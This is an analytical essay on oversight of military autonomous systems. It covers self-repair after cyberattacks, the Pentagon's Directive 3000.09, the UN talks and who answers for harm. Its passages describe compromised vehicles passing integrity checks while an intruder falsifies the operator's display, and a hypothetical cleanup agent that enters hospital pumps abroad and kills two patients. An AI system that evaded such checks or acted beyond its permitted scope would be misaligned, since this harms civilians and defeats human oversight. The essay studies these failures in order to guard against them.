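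A passed self-check gives less assurance after an attack than before one. Suppose a check never flags a healthy vehicle but misses one in 20 compromised ones. If one vehicle in 1,000 is compromised at the start of a mission, only about one in 20,000 of those that pass will be compromised. After an attack and a repair, the chance that the attacker is still present might be one in two, and about one in 21 of the vehicles that pass will then be compromised. A designer who uses the same rule in both situations accepts a risk almost 1,000 times as high after the attack.

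The acceptable risk depends on what an attacker could do with the vehicle. Continuing a mission after a repair may be reasonable for a truck carrying water along an empty road, but not for an armed vehicle near a town. A sensible rule would let a repaired vehicle drive, navigate and return, but keep its weapons locked until a person had examined it or a trusted module had confirmed far more than the software's hashes. Requiring an operator to approve each shot would not be enough, because a compromised vehicle could show the operator a false target.

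However, if every vehicle turns back after an attack, an enemy can stop a convoy with a harmless intrusion, much as jamming could stop uncrewed fighters from firing if they need a communications link to do so. The Defense Science Board's 2020 study listed making operators lose trust in a system as one way to defeat it. Commanders therefore have to choose the rule for each mission before departure, and they should know whether they are accepting a default that an engineer set for a different mission.

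The limits on repair need the same attention and should specify which subsystems the software may shut down while the vehicle is moving, how many times it may reload the same program, and which functions it must never restore without permission. None of the published experiments tested such limits on an armed vehicle.

Nobody can stop a vehicle that is out of contact. When the link works, the vehicle must verify that a stop order comes from its owner, because an attacker could send one too. HACMS passed only authenticated commands to the flight computer. But if an attacker has corrupted the program that checks commands, the owner still can't stop the vehicle, so a sidecar or a separate radio receiver would need its own way to halt it.

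Repair can also destroy the best evidence of who attacked and how, because reloading a clean program overwrites the malware. The sidecar would have to copy the corrupted program first. It would also have to log, with times, the result of each check, the subsystems it isolated and the rule that allowed the mission to continue. It could send a summary once contact was restored, in case the vehicle never came back. If the vehicle later ran someone over, investigators could then tell whether a flawed check had cleared it, or whether it had failed a sound check and continued because its commander had allowed it to.

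## The rules: the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the UN talks

A commander who lets a repaired vehicle continue its mission sets limits on its software and must also obey limits set higher up. For American weapons that choose their own targets, the main limits are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It regulates how the department designs, tests, approves and uses such weapons, and it replaced the 2012 version on which the Defense Science Board had relied. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office worked on the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

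### Appropriate human judgment

The directive's central rule is that a weapon must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording has not changed since 2012, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes it as a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations.

The word "appropriate" lets the standard vary with the situation. A crew defending a ship against a salvo of missiles may exercise judgment by switching on an automatic mode, while staff planning to bomb a building have time to examine the target. But the directive doesn't specify how much judgment is appropriate in each situation, and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revision for not clarifying this.

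The rule also concerns only what the design allows, so a display that shows a pilot everything relevant would satisfy it even if the pilot approved every shot without looking. Other provisions partly fill this gap. Operators must use the weapon with appropriate care and obey the law of war, the armed services must certify operators' training, and the controls must make clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform.

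A more concrete provision requires the weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask the operator before continuing. This is useful for an uncrewed fighter that has lost track of its target, but the rule's effect depends on how much time and space the commander allowed.

Under the 2012 version, if an operator selected the targets for an uncrewed weapon, the weapon was not to start selecting its own when communications failed. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. Some of the protection survives, because a weapon designed to select its own targets after losing contact would now count as autonomous and would normally need senior approval. Neither version forbids a weapon from finishing an attack that the operator ordered before the link failed.

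### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further ...". It still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and guide the weapon to its target.

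The boundary therefore depends on what counts as a specific group. A particular formation of enemy tanks is one, but a model of tank is not. An operator who orders an attack on the four tanks crossing a bridge has selected the targets, but if the order covers any tank of a given model within ten kilometres, the weapon selects them.

Under this test, the classification of an uncrewed fighter depends on what General White meant by "pilot-defined parameters". If the pilot picks out each target aircraft, the fighter is semi-autonomous. If the software fires at whatever matches a description, the fighter is autonomous and would need senior approval.

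### Who has to approve it

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The officials must check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

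Several types of weapon can skip this review, although the rules on testing, training and human judgment still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles under the same two conditions
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

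The defensive exemptions reflect the problem of saturation attacks. When 50 drones attack a base at once, an operator cannot choose a target for each interceptor in time.

The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or anything that is not a weapon system. The exemption for mines could matter for the Defense Science Board's proposed minefield of armed underwater vehicles. A vehicle that recognises a ship and pursues it behaves more like a torpedo than a mine, but the directive does not define a mine, so whether the three officials review the vehicle could depend on whether it is called one.

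The directive also applies only to the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border forces. Exports go through the existing procedures for arms transfers, and Human Rights Watch warned that the United States would lose exclusive control over exported weapons.

### Applying the directive to the four ideas

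| System | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software that recommends targets or missions | Probably not, if it is separate from any weapon | No |
| Unarmed scouting swarm, as in OFFSET | No | No |
| Armed swarm sent against targets that an operator selected | Yes | No |
| Armed swarm that attacks anything of a given type | Yes | Yes, unless a defensive exemption applies |
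| Software that detects intrusions on the Internet of Things | No | No |
| Software that enters other people's devices to remove malware | No, as a cyber capability | No |
| Self-repair on an unarmed truck | No | No |
| Self-repair on an armed vehicle | Yes, as part of the weapon | Only if the weapon selects its own targets |

Only the swarm proposal would clearly require senior review, and only for some swarms. The Board's exploding quadcopters would qualify because they attack any transmitter that meets certain criteria. This narrow scope is reasonable for a rule meant to prevent weapons from attacking the wrong target, since a detector that raises a false alarm does not fire on anyone. But software that breaks into a stranger's network can cause serious damage, and the directive does not cover it, so any limits have to come from the rules on cyber operations.

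The Pentagon's directive has another gap. If an operator selects every target for the armed vehicle's gun, the vehicle is semi-autonomous. Its software could then decide after a cyberattack that the gun is safe to use again, and this would not trigger senior review, even though the attacker might still control what the operator sees.

Planning software is the hardest case, because it can influence who dies without controlling a weapon. CSIS wants the Pentagon to widen its definitions so that the whole software "kill chain", from detection to strike, counts as a weapon system. Under the present definitions, a tool like Maven would probably still not need senior review, because a semi-autonomous system can point out targets to an operator. But the directive's other requirements would apply, including the requirement that staff be able to audit data sources. That requirement is directly relevant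 to the Minab strike, where nobody noticed how old a database entry was.

The objection is that almost everything an air staff uses contributes to a strike, including weather forecasts and maps. A narrower definition could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets. It would still cover the step at which the school was reportedly recommended as a target.

### Testing, tampering and later changes

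The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unexpected emergent behaviour. It defines failure broadly, including operator error, jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and interference with the supply chain. The aim is to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, but the directive does not specify what those levels are.

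Designers also have to protect the weapon against tampering, in proportion to the harm an intruder could do, and testers have to attack its software repeatedly. Self-repair makes testing harder because the directive calls for extra testing of each new "operating state", as the Pentagon's chief operational tester directs. A vehicle with ten subsystems, each either working or isolated, could be in any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Testers would have to group them, for instance by checking that the gun stays locked in every state where the camera is isolated.

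Before fielding a weapon, the military must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct faults. Each correction creates a version that the original tests did not cover. Changes after initial operational testing need "appropriate" further tests, and a weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer applies. A working group can advise on whether a change is big enough, but only when an armed service or agency asks, so the organisation that wants the new version makes the initial judgment about whether to seek review.

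The directive also calls for weapons to be monitored in service. The Government Accountability Office looked at ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in October 2026, and officials from three of them did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems continuously after deployment. Officials from four said their projects' requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office responsible for teaching those principles had filled three of its ten posts. The findings suggest that the Pentagon is short of the staff needed for the monitoring the directive promises, but they do not establish that anyone broke the directive, because some projects were at an early stage and not all were weapons.

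### Which version is in force

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is the latest available.

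The Pentagon could have finished a revision without publishing it, since it did not announce the new version of its targeting doctrine that it approved in April. Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to the doctrine, a human in the loop currently initiates actions, but there will be systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also states that the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". It warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

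In reply, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This commitment is stronger than the one in the directive. It may accurately describe present practice, but the Pentagon could abandon a press statement much more easily than a rule.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the memorandum could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare, but the text is ambiguous. It criticises "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations, but also calls for reliable, controllable AI and holds commanders accountable at every level.

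Congress could make some of the rules harder to change. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee put its own rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft defence bill, while the House version mainly tells the Pentagon to update the directive. The association considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass. A law would also bind the Deputy Secretary of Defense, who can currently waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

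### Limits set by suppliers

In early 2026 Anthropic, a Pentagon supplier, tried to hold the department to stricter limits. It refused to let the Pentagon use its language model Claude, which was part of Maven, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and held that the government, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces fight. It designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company went to court.

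By October 2026 Anthropic had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. Such a request normally follows a loss before a smaller panel of judges.

Key terms in the dispute are also unclear. The directive has no category called "fully autonomous weapons", and Tan's article describes a lack of agreement even on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the directive, a model that suggests targets to an analyst would not make a weapon autonomous, but the same model could if it chose targets for a drone that then attacked without human approval.

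Trump's June memorandum goes beyond this one company and instructs agencies to ensure that no supplier can disable a military AI system, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

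A remote off-switch and a written limit on use raise different problems, though. A supplier who could shut down a system during a battle would endanger the soldiers relying on it, so the government has good reason to forbid that. A limit agreed before the sale gives commanders time to find another product, and it can reflect what the supplier knows about the model's weaknesses. But contract limits are a poor substitute for a public rule, because they depend on the judgment of companies that voters cannot remove, and a government can often buy from a competitor with fewer scruples.

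The ban on unapproved changes also helps investigators. If suppliers must tell the government before they materially modify a model, investigators are more likely to find out which version was running when something went wrong.

### Legal review when the software changes

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. Government lawyers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target.

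The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed legal review before fielding. The armed services must also arrange legal reviews when they modify autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons.

"Means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon", so it might cover planning software that selects targets, even though the directive probably doesn't. States differ on how far the duty to conduct reviews extends, and most publish little about them.

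Lawyers can assess an ordinary shell by examining its fixed design and intended use, but for software that recognises targets, the answer depends on where the weapon operates. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian truck in 1,000 for a missile launcher. On a front line with 50 civilian trucks, there is about a 5 percent chance that it makes any such mistake. In a region with 20,000 trucks that it might examine, it would make about 20. If engineers then adjust the software to find camouflaged launchers and the error rate rises to one in 200, the expected number of mistakes in that region rises to 100, although the drone, its warhead and its official purpose are unchanged.

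A lawyer's approval of the original drone for use on the front line does not cover the updated drone for use in the region. A sound approval would therefore specify the version, the permitted surroundings and a maximum error rate, and any change outside those terms would require a new review. Small changes could be approved quickly. But it is difficult to measure the error rate again each time with trucks and terrain that resemble the real ones, especially for armed forces that issue updates every few weeks.

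A Pentagon software policy in force since 8 September 2026 requires people to review any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, and requires software teams to record the models and versions they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These checks on the code help, but they do not replace a lawyer's assessment of what the changed weapon will do.

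The department is also speeding up legal reviews. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth called for reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Ten days may be plenty for reviewing an interceptor that only chases drones away from towns, but it would be a short time for reviewing a weapon whose lawfulness depends on test data that nobody has yet collected.

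### The UN talks

Governments have discussed international rules since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts has met since 2017. It decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including one that humans must retain responsibility because accountability cannot pass to machines. In 2023 states asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement for the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, but did not decide whether the agreement would be binding. Even if the conference adopted the elements, states would still have to negotiate a new protocol to create binding law, and it would bind only the states that accepted it.

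The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, built up a draft called the "rolling text". The 2025 version defined a lethal autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, and the group had further sessions in 2026 to amend it. The text would ban weapons that nobody can use within the law of war. For other autonomous weapons, it called for human judgment and control suited to the context, with measures such as limits on targets, duration and area, testing, training and legal review. In September 2025, 42 states declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations.

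The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, has voted separately on autonomous weapons. Its disarmament committee backed resolutions on them by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024 but against in 2025. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show that only a few states, several of them makers of advanced weapons, oppose further work.

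More than 120 states want a treaty, with Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Costa Rica among the most active. They argue that a machine should not have the power to take a human life, that existing law was written for human decision-makers, and that voluntary principles will not restrain states in an arms race. The UN Secretary-General has also called for one.

Russia considers existing law sufficient and opposes a new binding agreement. India has called such an agreement premature. The United States has also argued that the law of war already applies to every weapon, and has favoured voluntary good practice. American officials add that a broad ban might block precise weapons that can reduce civilian casualties. China supports a ban in principle but defines the forbidden weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. For example, its definition covers only weapons that nobody can stop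 once they start.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed in 2021 to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed strict limits on the type of target, the length and area of the operation, and the number of attacks. These weapons would be used only where there are no civilians, and a human would have to be able to intervene in time.

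The ICRC's proposal would restrict weapons more in practice than a general demand for human judgment. Russia's V2U drones without a modem would break its requirement for timely human intervention, however accurate they are. The Board's quadcopters target radios, not people as such, but they might still fail the predictability test, and the proposal would ban them wherever civilians were present. But jamming could disable any weapon that must let a human intervene, which helps explain why states that expect jamming resist the rule.

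The 2025 draft largely restates existing law on accountability. States answer for wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons, individuals can still be prosecuted, and people must remain responsible throughout a weapon's life. The draft would not create a new crime, court or compensation fund. It also would not cover the strike on the school in Minab, because people approved that target and the missiles did not select it.

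## Who answers when an autonomous system does harm

The draft UN text would require people to remain responsible for an autonomous weapon throughout its life. Some philosophers doubt that this can be fair, because the weapon might cause a death that nobody chose, foresaw or could have prevented. They call such a case a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. The manufacturer tells users what a product will do, and users decide what to do with it. A user who burns down a house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that. In this account, people are responsible for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.

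Matthias argued that machines which keep learning break this arrangement. He imagined a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records which kinds were easy to cross, and one day drives into a hole. The operator did not steer it there. The programmer's method was sound, but the rover's route depended on pictures it took after it landed. Machines that learn by trial and error must make some errors, so their designers have to permit those errors. Matthias concluded that blaming either the operator or the programmer would be unjust, and he did not think society would give up such machines.

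Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagined an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because its software calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned and nobody gave a confusing order. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it.
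2. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee.
3. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon can choose wrong targets, and the more it learns and decides for itself, the less they can predict.
4. The commander ordered the mission, but the order did not determine which target the machine chose.
5. The machine cannot answer for the deaths, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
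6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control their choices and who are too young to answer for what they do.

He accepted that the weapons of 2007 were more like long-range artillery, whose commanders answer for shells that go astray. Most weapons now in use are probably closer to artillery than to his aircraft, since there is no public evidence that they learn new behaviour during a mission. But he thought a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision. For example, a fighter pilot who fires at a symbol marked "enemy" relies on the software that assigned the label.

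### Replies to the argument

A commander can answer for taking a risk without being able to predict the particular mistake. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong vehicle in 1 percent of attacks. A commander who orders 200 attacks cannot know which will go wrong, but should expect about two mistakes and has an 87 percent chance of at least one. Surgeons, drivers and artillery officers also act on probabilities, and people rightly blame them for taking excessive risks. Matthias therefore seems too quick to dismiss such statistical knowledge on the grounds that it does not guarantee against error.

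Sparrow answers that a machine that really chooses its targets differs from an inaccurate gun. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this as incoherent, arguing that the machine is responsible for any genuine decisions it makes, and that otherwise the people behind it are responsible. The comparison with child soldiers suggests that there can be a case in between, but it also suggests a solution. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children and using them to fight. The judges did not need to decide who was to blame for each shot a child fired, because sending children into battle was itself a crime.

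The remaining case is a commander who relied on careful tests that turned out to be wrong. This happens with ordinary weapons too, as when a properly inspected shell has a hidden flaw and kills a family, and nobody deserves blame. Sparrow allows for such accidents and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. The dispute therefore depends partly on how often autonomous weapons will cause harm that competent testing could not have revealed, and nobody has good data on that.

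Responsibility can also belong to several people. Longo cites research by Merel Ekelhof showing that military targeting already divides decisions among so many people that no one controls the whole process. He suggests matching each person's responsibility to their authority, so that engineers answer for how a display shows uncertainty and commanders for the mission's purpose and acceptable risk. People who share responsibility can each be fully to blame, as when two officers each skip a check that would have saved a life. But if nobody assigned the checks beforehand, each officer can plausibly say the other was supposed to do them.

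Longo also cites Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, who distinguish the lack of anyone to blame afterwards from an "active responsibility gap", in which nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. An organisation can close the active gap before anything goes wrong by giving someone the job of preventing harm.

Finally, the law can require compensation without blaming anyone. Matthias noted that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) objects that such compensation is not accountability, because it punishes nobody and does not show that justice has been done. The objection holds when somebody is guilty, but a survivor who has lost a leg needs treatment whether or not anyone is to blame.

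### Prosecuting a person

Criminal liability depends on what the defendant was thinking. Suppose an officer sends a drone to attack vehicles on a road, and it destroys a bus full of civilians.

| State of mind | What the officer thought | Could it be a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Wanted to kill the passengers | Yes |
| Knowledge | Was practically certain that the drone would hit civilians | Generally yes |
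| Recklessness | Knew of a serious risk and took it anyway | Courts differ |
| Negligence | Should have seen the risk but did not | Generally no |

The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that recklessness was enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. The International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge, and the United States has not joined the court. Most mistakes with autonomous weapons would fall in the last two rows, so Human Rights Watch expects operators and commanders to be directly liable only in rare cases.

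National military law offers lesser charges, such as dereliction of duty, which an American officer can commit through neglect alone. Armed forces often use administrative discipline instead. After a US aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 personnel but prosecuted none, and said that the errors were not war crimes because they were unintentional. The aircraft had a human crew, so intent can be hard to prove even without autonomous weapons.

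Command responsibility covers commanders who should have known of a crime, but it requires a subordinate who committed one. An article on Rethinking SLIC, a website about liability for international crimes, points out that a robot cannot form a guilty mind, so there may be no underlying crime. Human Rights Watch adds that a commander may be unable to foresee what the machine will do or stop it in time, and cannot meaningfully punish it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that there could be reasons to punish a sufficiently sophisticated robot, but no present weapon is close to being that sophisticated.

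Treating the machine as a subordinate is probably a mistake. A commander who keeps launching a drone after reports that it attacks ambulances is using a weapon recklessly, and prosecutors can charge that decision directly. Command responsibility remains useful for the people involved in using the machine. If targeting staff commit a crime by knowingly approving unlawful strikes, their commander may be liable for failing to stop them.

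### Making a state pay

A state cannot avoid its duty to make reparation by arguing that a drone made the decision, but it has that duty only if it broke a rule. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and not every mistaken strike violates it. On the usual view, a state that took every feasible precaution and still hit a civilian bus by mistake owes no reparation.

Victims also struggle to enforce the duty. Their own government normally has to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. In 2012 the court held that Italian judges could not hear claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes, because one state is generally immune from suit in another's courts.

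The Iran Air case shows that victims' families can receive compensation without a court ruling on who was at fault. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which had a highly automated air-defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew had mistaken the plane for a fighter. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranian victims without admitting liability.

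### Suing the manufacturer

Families of the Iran Air victims also sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992, holding that there was "no duty of reasonable care" towards people against whom the military directs force. Human Rights Watch cited this rule in 2025 as a major obstacle to claims over autonomous weapons. The US government is immune from most claims about policy choices, wartime combat and events abroad.

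Another obstacle comes from a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Boyle*, about a Marine pilot who died in a helicopter crash. His family blamed the design of the emergency escape hatch. The court barred such claims where the military has approved a design, as Fritze (2026), in *Supreme Court allows soldier injured in Bagram suicide bombing to sue contractor*, explains. A manufacturer has this defence if it meets three conditions:

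- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment matched them
- the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

In April 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court made clear that contractors do not have blanket immunity in a war zone. Winston Hencely, an American soldier, was badly injured in 2016 when an Afghan employee of a subcontractor blew himself up at Bagram Air Base. Army investigators found that the main contractor, Fluor, had failed to supervise the man. Lower courts dismissed Hencely's claim because Fluor was working under military command in wartime. The Supreme Court revived the claim by six votes to three, holding that state law gives way only where the contractor's conduct "can fairly be treated as the military's own conduct or decision". Justice Samuel Alito objected in his dissent that juries would judge military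 decisions.

Hencely has not yet won his case. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense* (2026), Fluor may still argue that the Army approved much of Fluor's conduct, since the Army knew of the attacker's past links to the Taliban when it allowed Fluor to employ him.

The ruling is of limited help to people suing weapon makers. FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield* notes that *Boyle* concerned a contract to buy equipment, whereas Fluor was providing services. A company that built exactly what the Pentagon approved keeps the *Boyle* defence.

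But autonomy makes it harder to say what the Pentagon approved. Suppose the Pentagon requires a drone to recognise 95 percent of missile launchers and lets the company choose the training pictures. The company uses few pictures of civilian lorries, and the drone attacks a milk tanker. Because the Pentagon didn't specify the pictures, a claimant could argue that the choice that caused the error was the company's own. No court appears to have decided a case like this.

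A claimant would still have to prove that the weapon was defective. Human Rights Watch points out that a wrongful death does not prove a fault in the software, and that there may be no comparable weapon with a safer design. Much of the evidence would be secret. American soldiers injured by their own side's equipment may have the best chance. They cannot sue the government, as Task & Purpose's *Military contractors no longer have ‘immunity’ to lawsuits brought by troops* explains, so they can sue only the manufacturer.

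### War torts

In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could seriously violate the law of war without anyone having the guilty mind that a war crime requires. She proposed instead that states pay for such violations, which she called "war torts" after the legal term for civil wrongs. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

In the wider version, a family would have to show that the attack injured them, but not that anyone was at fault or that the state broke a rule. This would remove the largest legal gap in state responsibility and give armed forces a financial reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes. But states would have to agree to create the system, and those that fight most have the least reason to join.

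### An attack plan approved in a minute

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that a criticism of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. The criticism that military AI creates a responsibility gap may likewise apply to some kinds and not others, as four hypothetical failures show.

In the first case, planning software proposes strikes on 40 targets, and a colonel approves them all in one minute, an average of 1.5 seconds each. One target is a depot the database lists as an ammunition store, but the enemy left it three years ago. The strike kills 31 people sheltering there.

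The software did nothing unpredictable, so Matthias's argument has little bearing on this case. Whether the colonel is to blame for taking only a minute depends on what happened beforehand. If specialists had spent the morning checking every target, the colonel was only adding a final signature, but if the colonel knew that nobody had checked them, the approval was reckless. Blame could also fall on the specialists, on the agency that let the entry go out of date, and on the general who set the pace. Wood and colleagues say that decision-support software may worsen automation bias and action bias, a preference for doing something over waiting. Whoever designed the approval process should have expected both.

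Prosecutors would find it very hard to show that anyone meant to kill civilians. They might charge the colonel with dereliction if an order required a check. The state has the clearest duty to pay, because looking at a recent photograph was a feasible precaution. A claim against the software company would be weak if the government supplied the data.

Investigators would need to know who opened the target's file and for how long, whether the screen showed how old the entry was, and whether anyone had warned that the database was unreliable. If six people each reasonably thought someone else had checked the information, there may be nobody to convict. The state would still owe reparation for running a process in which nobody checked it.

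### A swarm outside its area

A commander sends 30 armed drones to destroy military trucks inside a square four kilometres wide. Each drone may chase a truck up to 200 metres from where it took over, and must then hand the chase to a neighbouring drone. Five drones in turn chase a truck out of the square. The fifth destroys it a kilometre past the boundary, beside a market, and kills nine shoppers.

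Of the four cases, this comes closest to a true responsibility gap, because every drone followed its rule and nobody chose the result. But people could easily have prevented the strike by storing the square's fixed boundary in every drone and blocking fire beyond it. The designers deserve blame if they knew that the limit could move outwards, or if they ignored an obvious safeguard. The testers deserve some if they tested only one drone at a time, since they are supposed to look for emergent behaviour under the Pentagon's directive. The commander probably deserves none, having relied on a boundary that others had promised.

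Anyone's criminal conviction is unlikely. If the manufacturer's contract promised that the swarm would never attack outside the square, the swarm did not meet its specification, and the *Boyle* defence should fail. If the Pentagon had reviewed and approved the handover rule itself, the defence would probably succeed. An attack outside the planned area is not automatically unlawful, but the missing safeguard would be good evidence that the state did not take every feasible precaution.

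The evidence would include the handover messages, the exact rule, the contract and the list of situations testers had tried. Suppose it showed that testers had run thousands of careful simulations in which the swarm never left the square, and that a fixed boundary had failed for a reason nobody could have guessed. Then no one would deserve blame, the state might owe nothing, and only something like Crootof's wider scheme would pay the nine families.

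### A hospital's pumps

A US agency releases a software agent to remove a botnet from devices abroad. The agent finds the malware on 60 infusion pumps in a hospital in a neutral country. These pumps feed drugs to patients at a set rate. The agent deletes the malware and restarts the pumps, but 12 older ones do not come back on, and two patients die before nurses notice.

The officials who approved the agent without excluding medical devices, and any engineer who knew it had never been tested on old pumps, are the most obvious people to blame. The hospital may bear a little of the blame for not fixing a known flaw. The criminals who built the botnet installed the malware but did not restart anything.

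There is no armed conflict here, so there is no war crime. The hospital's country could charge the officials with breaking into computers but would rarely get them into court. It could also complain that the United States had violated its sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether entering a computer abroad is enough to violate sovereignty, and Britain has denied that any specific rule says so. The families could not easily sue the US government, because the claim arose abroad. They might have a better chance against a contractor whose agent had entered the hospital's systems despite an instruction to stay out of hospitals.

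To prove any of this, the families would need the pumps' own logs as well as the records that the owner of any device damaged in a botnet clean-up would need. The malware might have damaged the pumps so badly that they would have failed at the next restart anyway. A greater difficulty is that the families may never learn that an agent was there. In that case nobody answers for the deaths, although identifiable people could have.

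### A vehicle that passes its own check

An armed uncrewed vehicle guarding a road detects a cyber intrusion, reloads its software and passes its integrity check. Its unit's rules let it return to duty with its gun unlocked. But the intruder still has access to the vehicle's systems and alters the picture on the operator's screen so that a bus looks like an armoured carrier. The operator approves the shot and kills 14 people on the bus.

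The intruder meant to kill the civilians and is the guiltiest person in the case. If the intruder belongs to an enemy force, the act is a deliberate attack on civilians and a war crime. Sparrow's list of programmer, commander and machine omits the attacker, although armed forces expect attacks on their machines.

Among the people who build and operate the vehicle, responsibility depends on who knew how likely it was to be compromised even after passing the check. In the earlier example, about one in 21 of the vehicles that pass after a repair might still be compromised. An officer who knew this and unlocked the gun near a public road took a serious risk. If the officer saw only the word "passed" and so did not know the risk, the people who chose what to display bear more of the responsibility. If the manufacturer knew how often its check failed and did not tell the Pentagon, it loses the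 *Boyle* defence.

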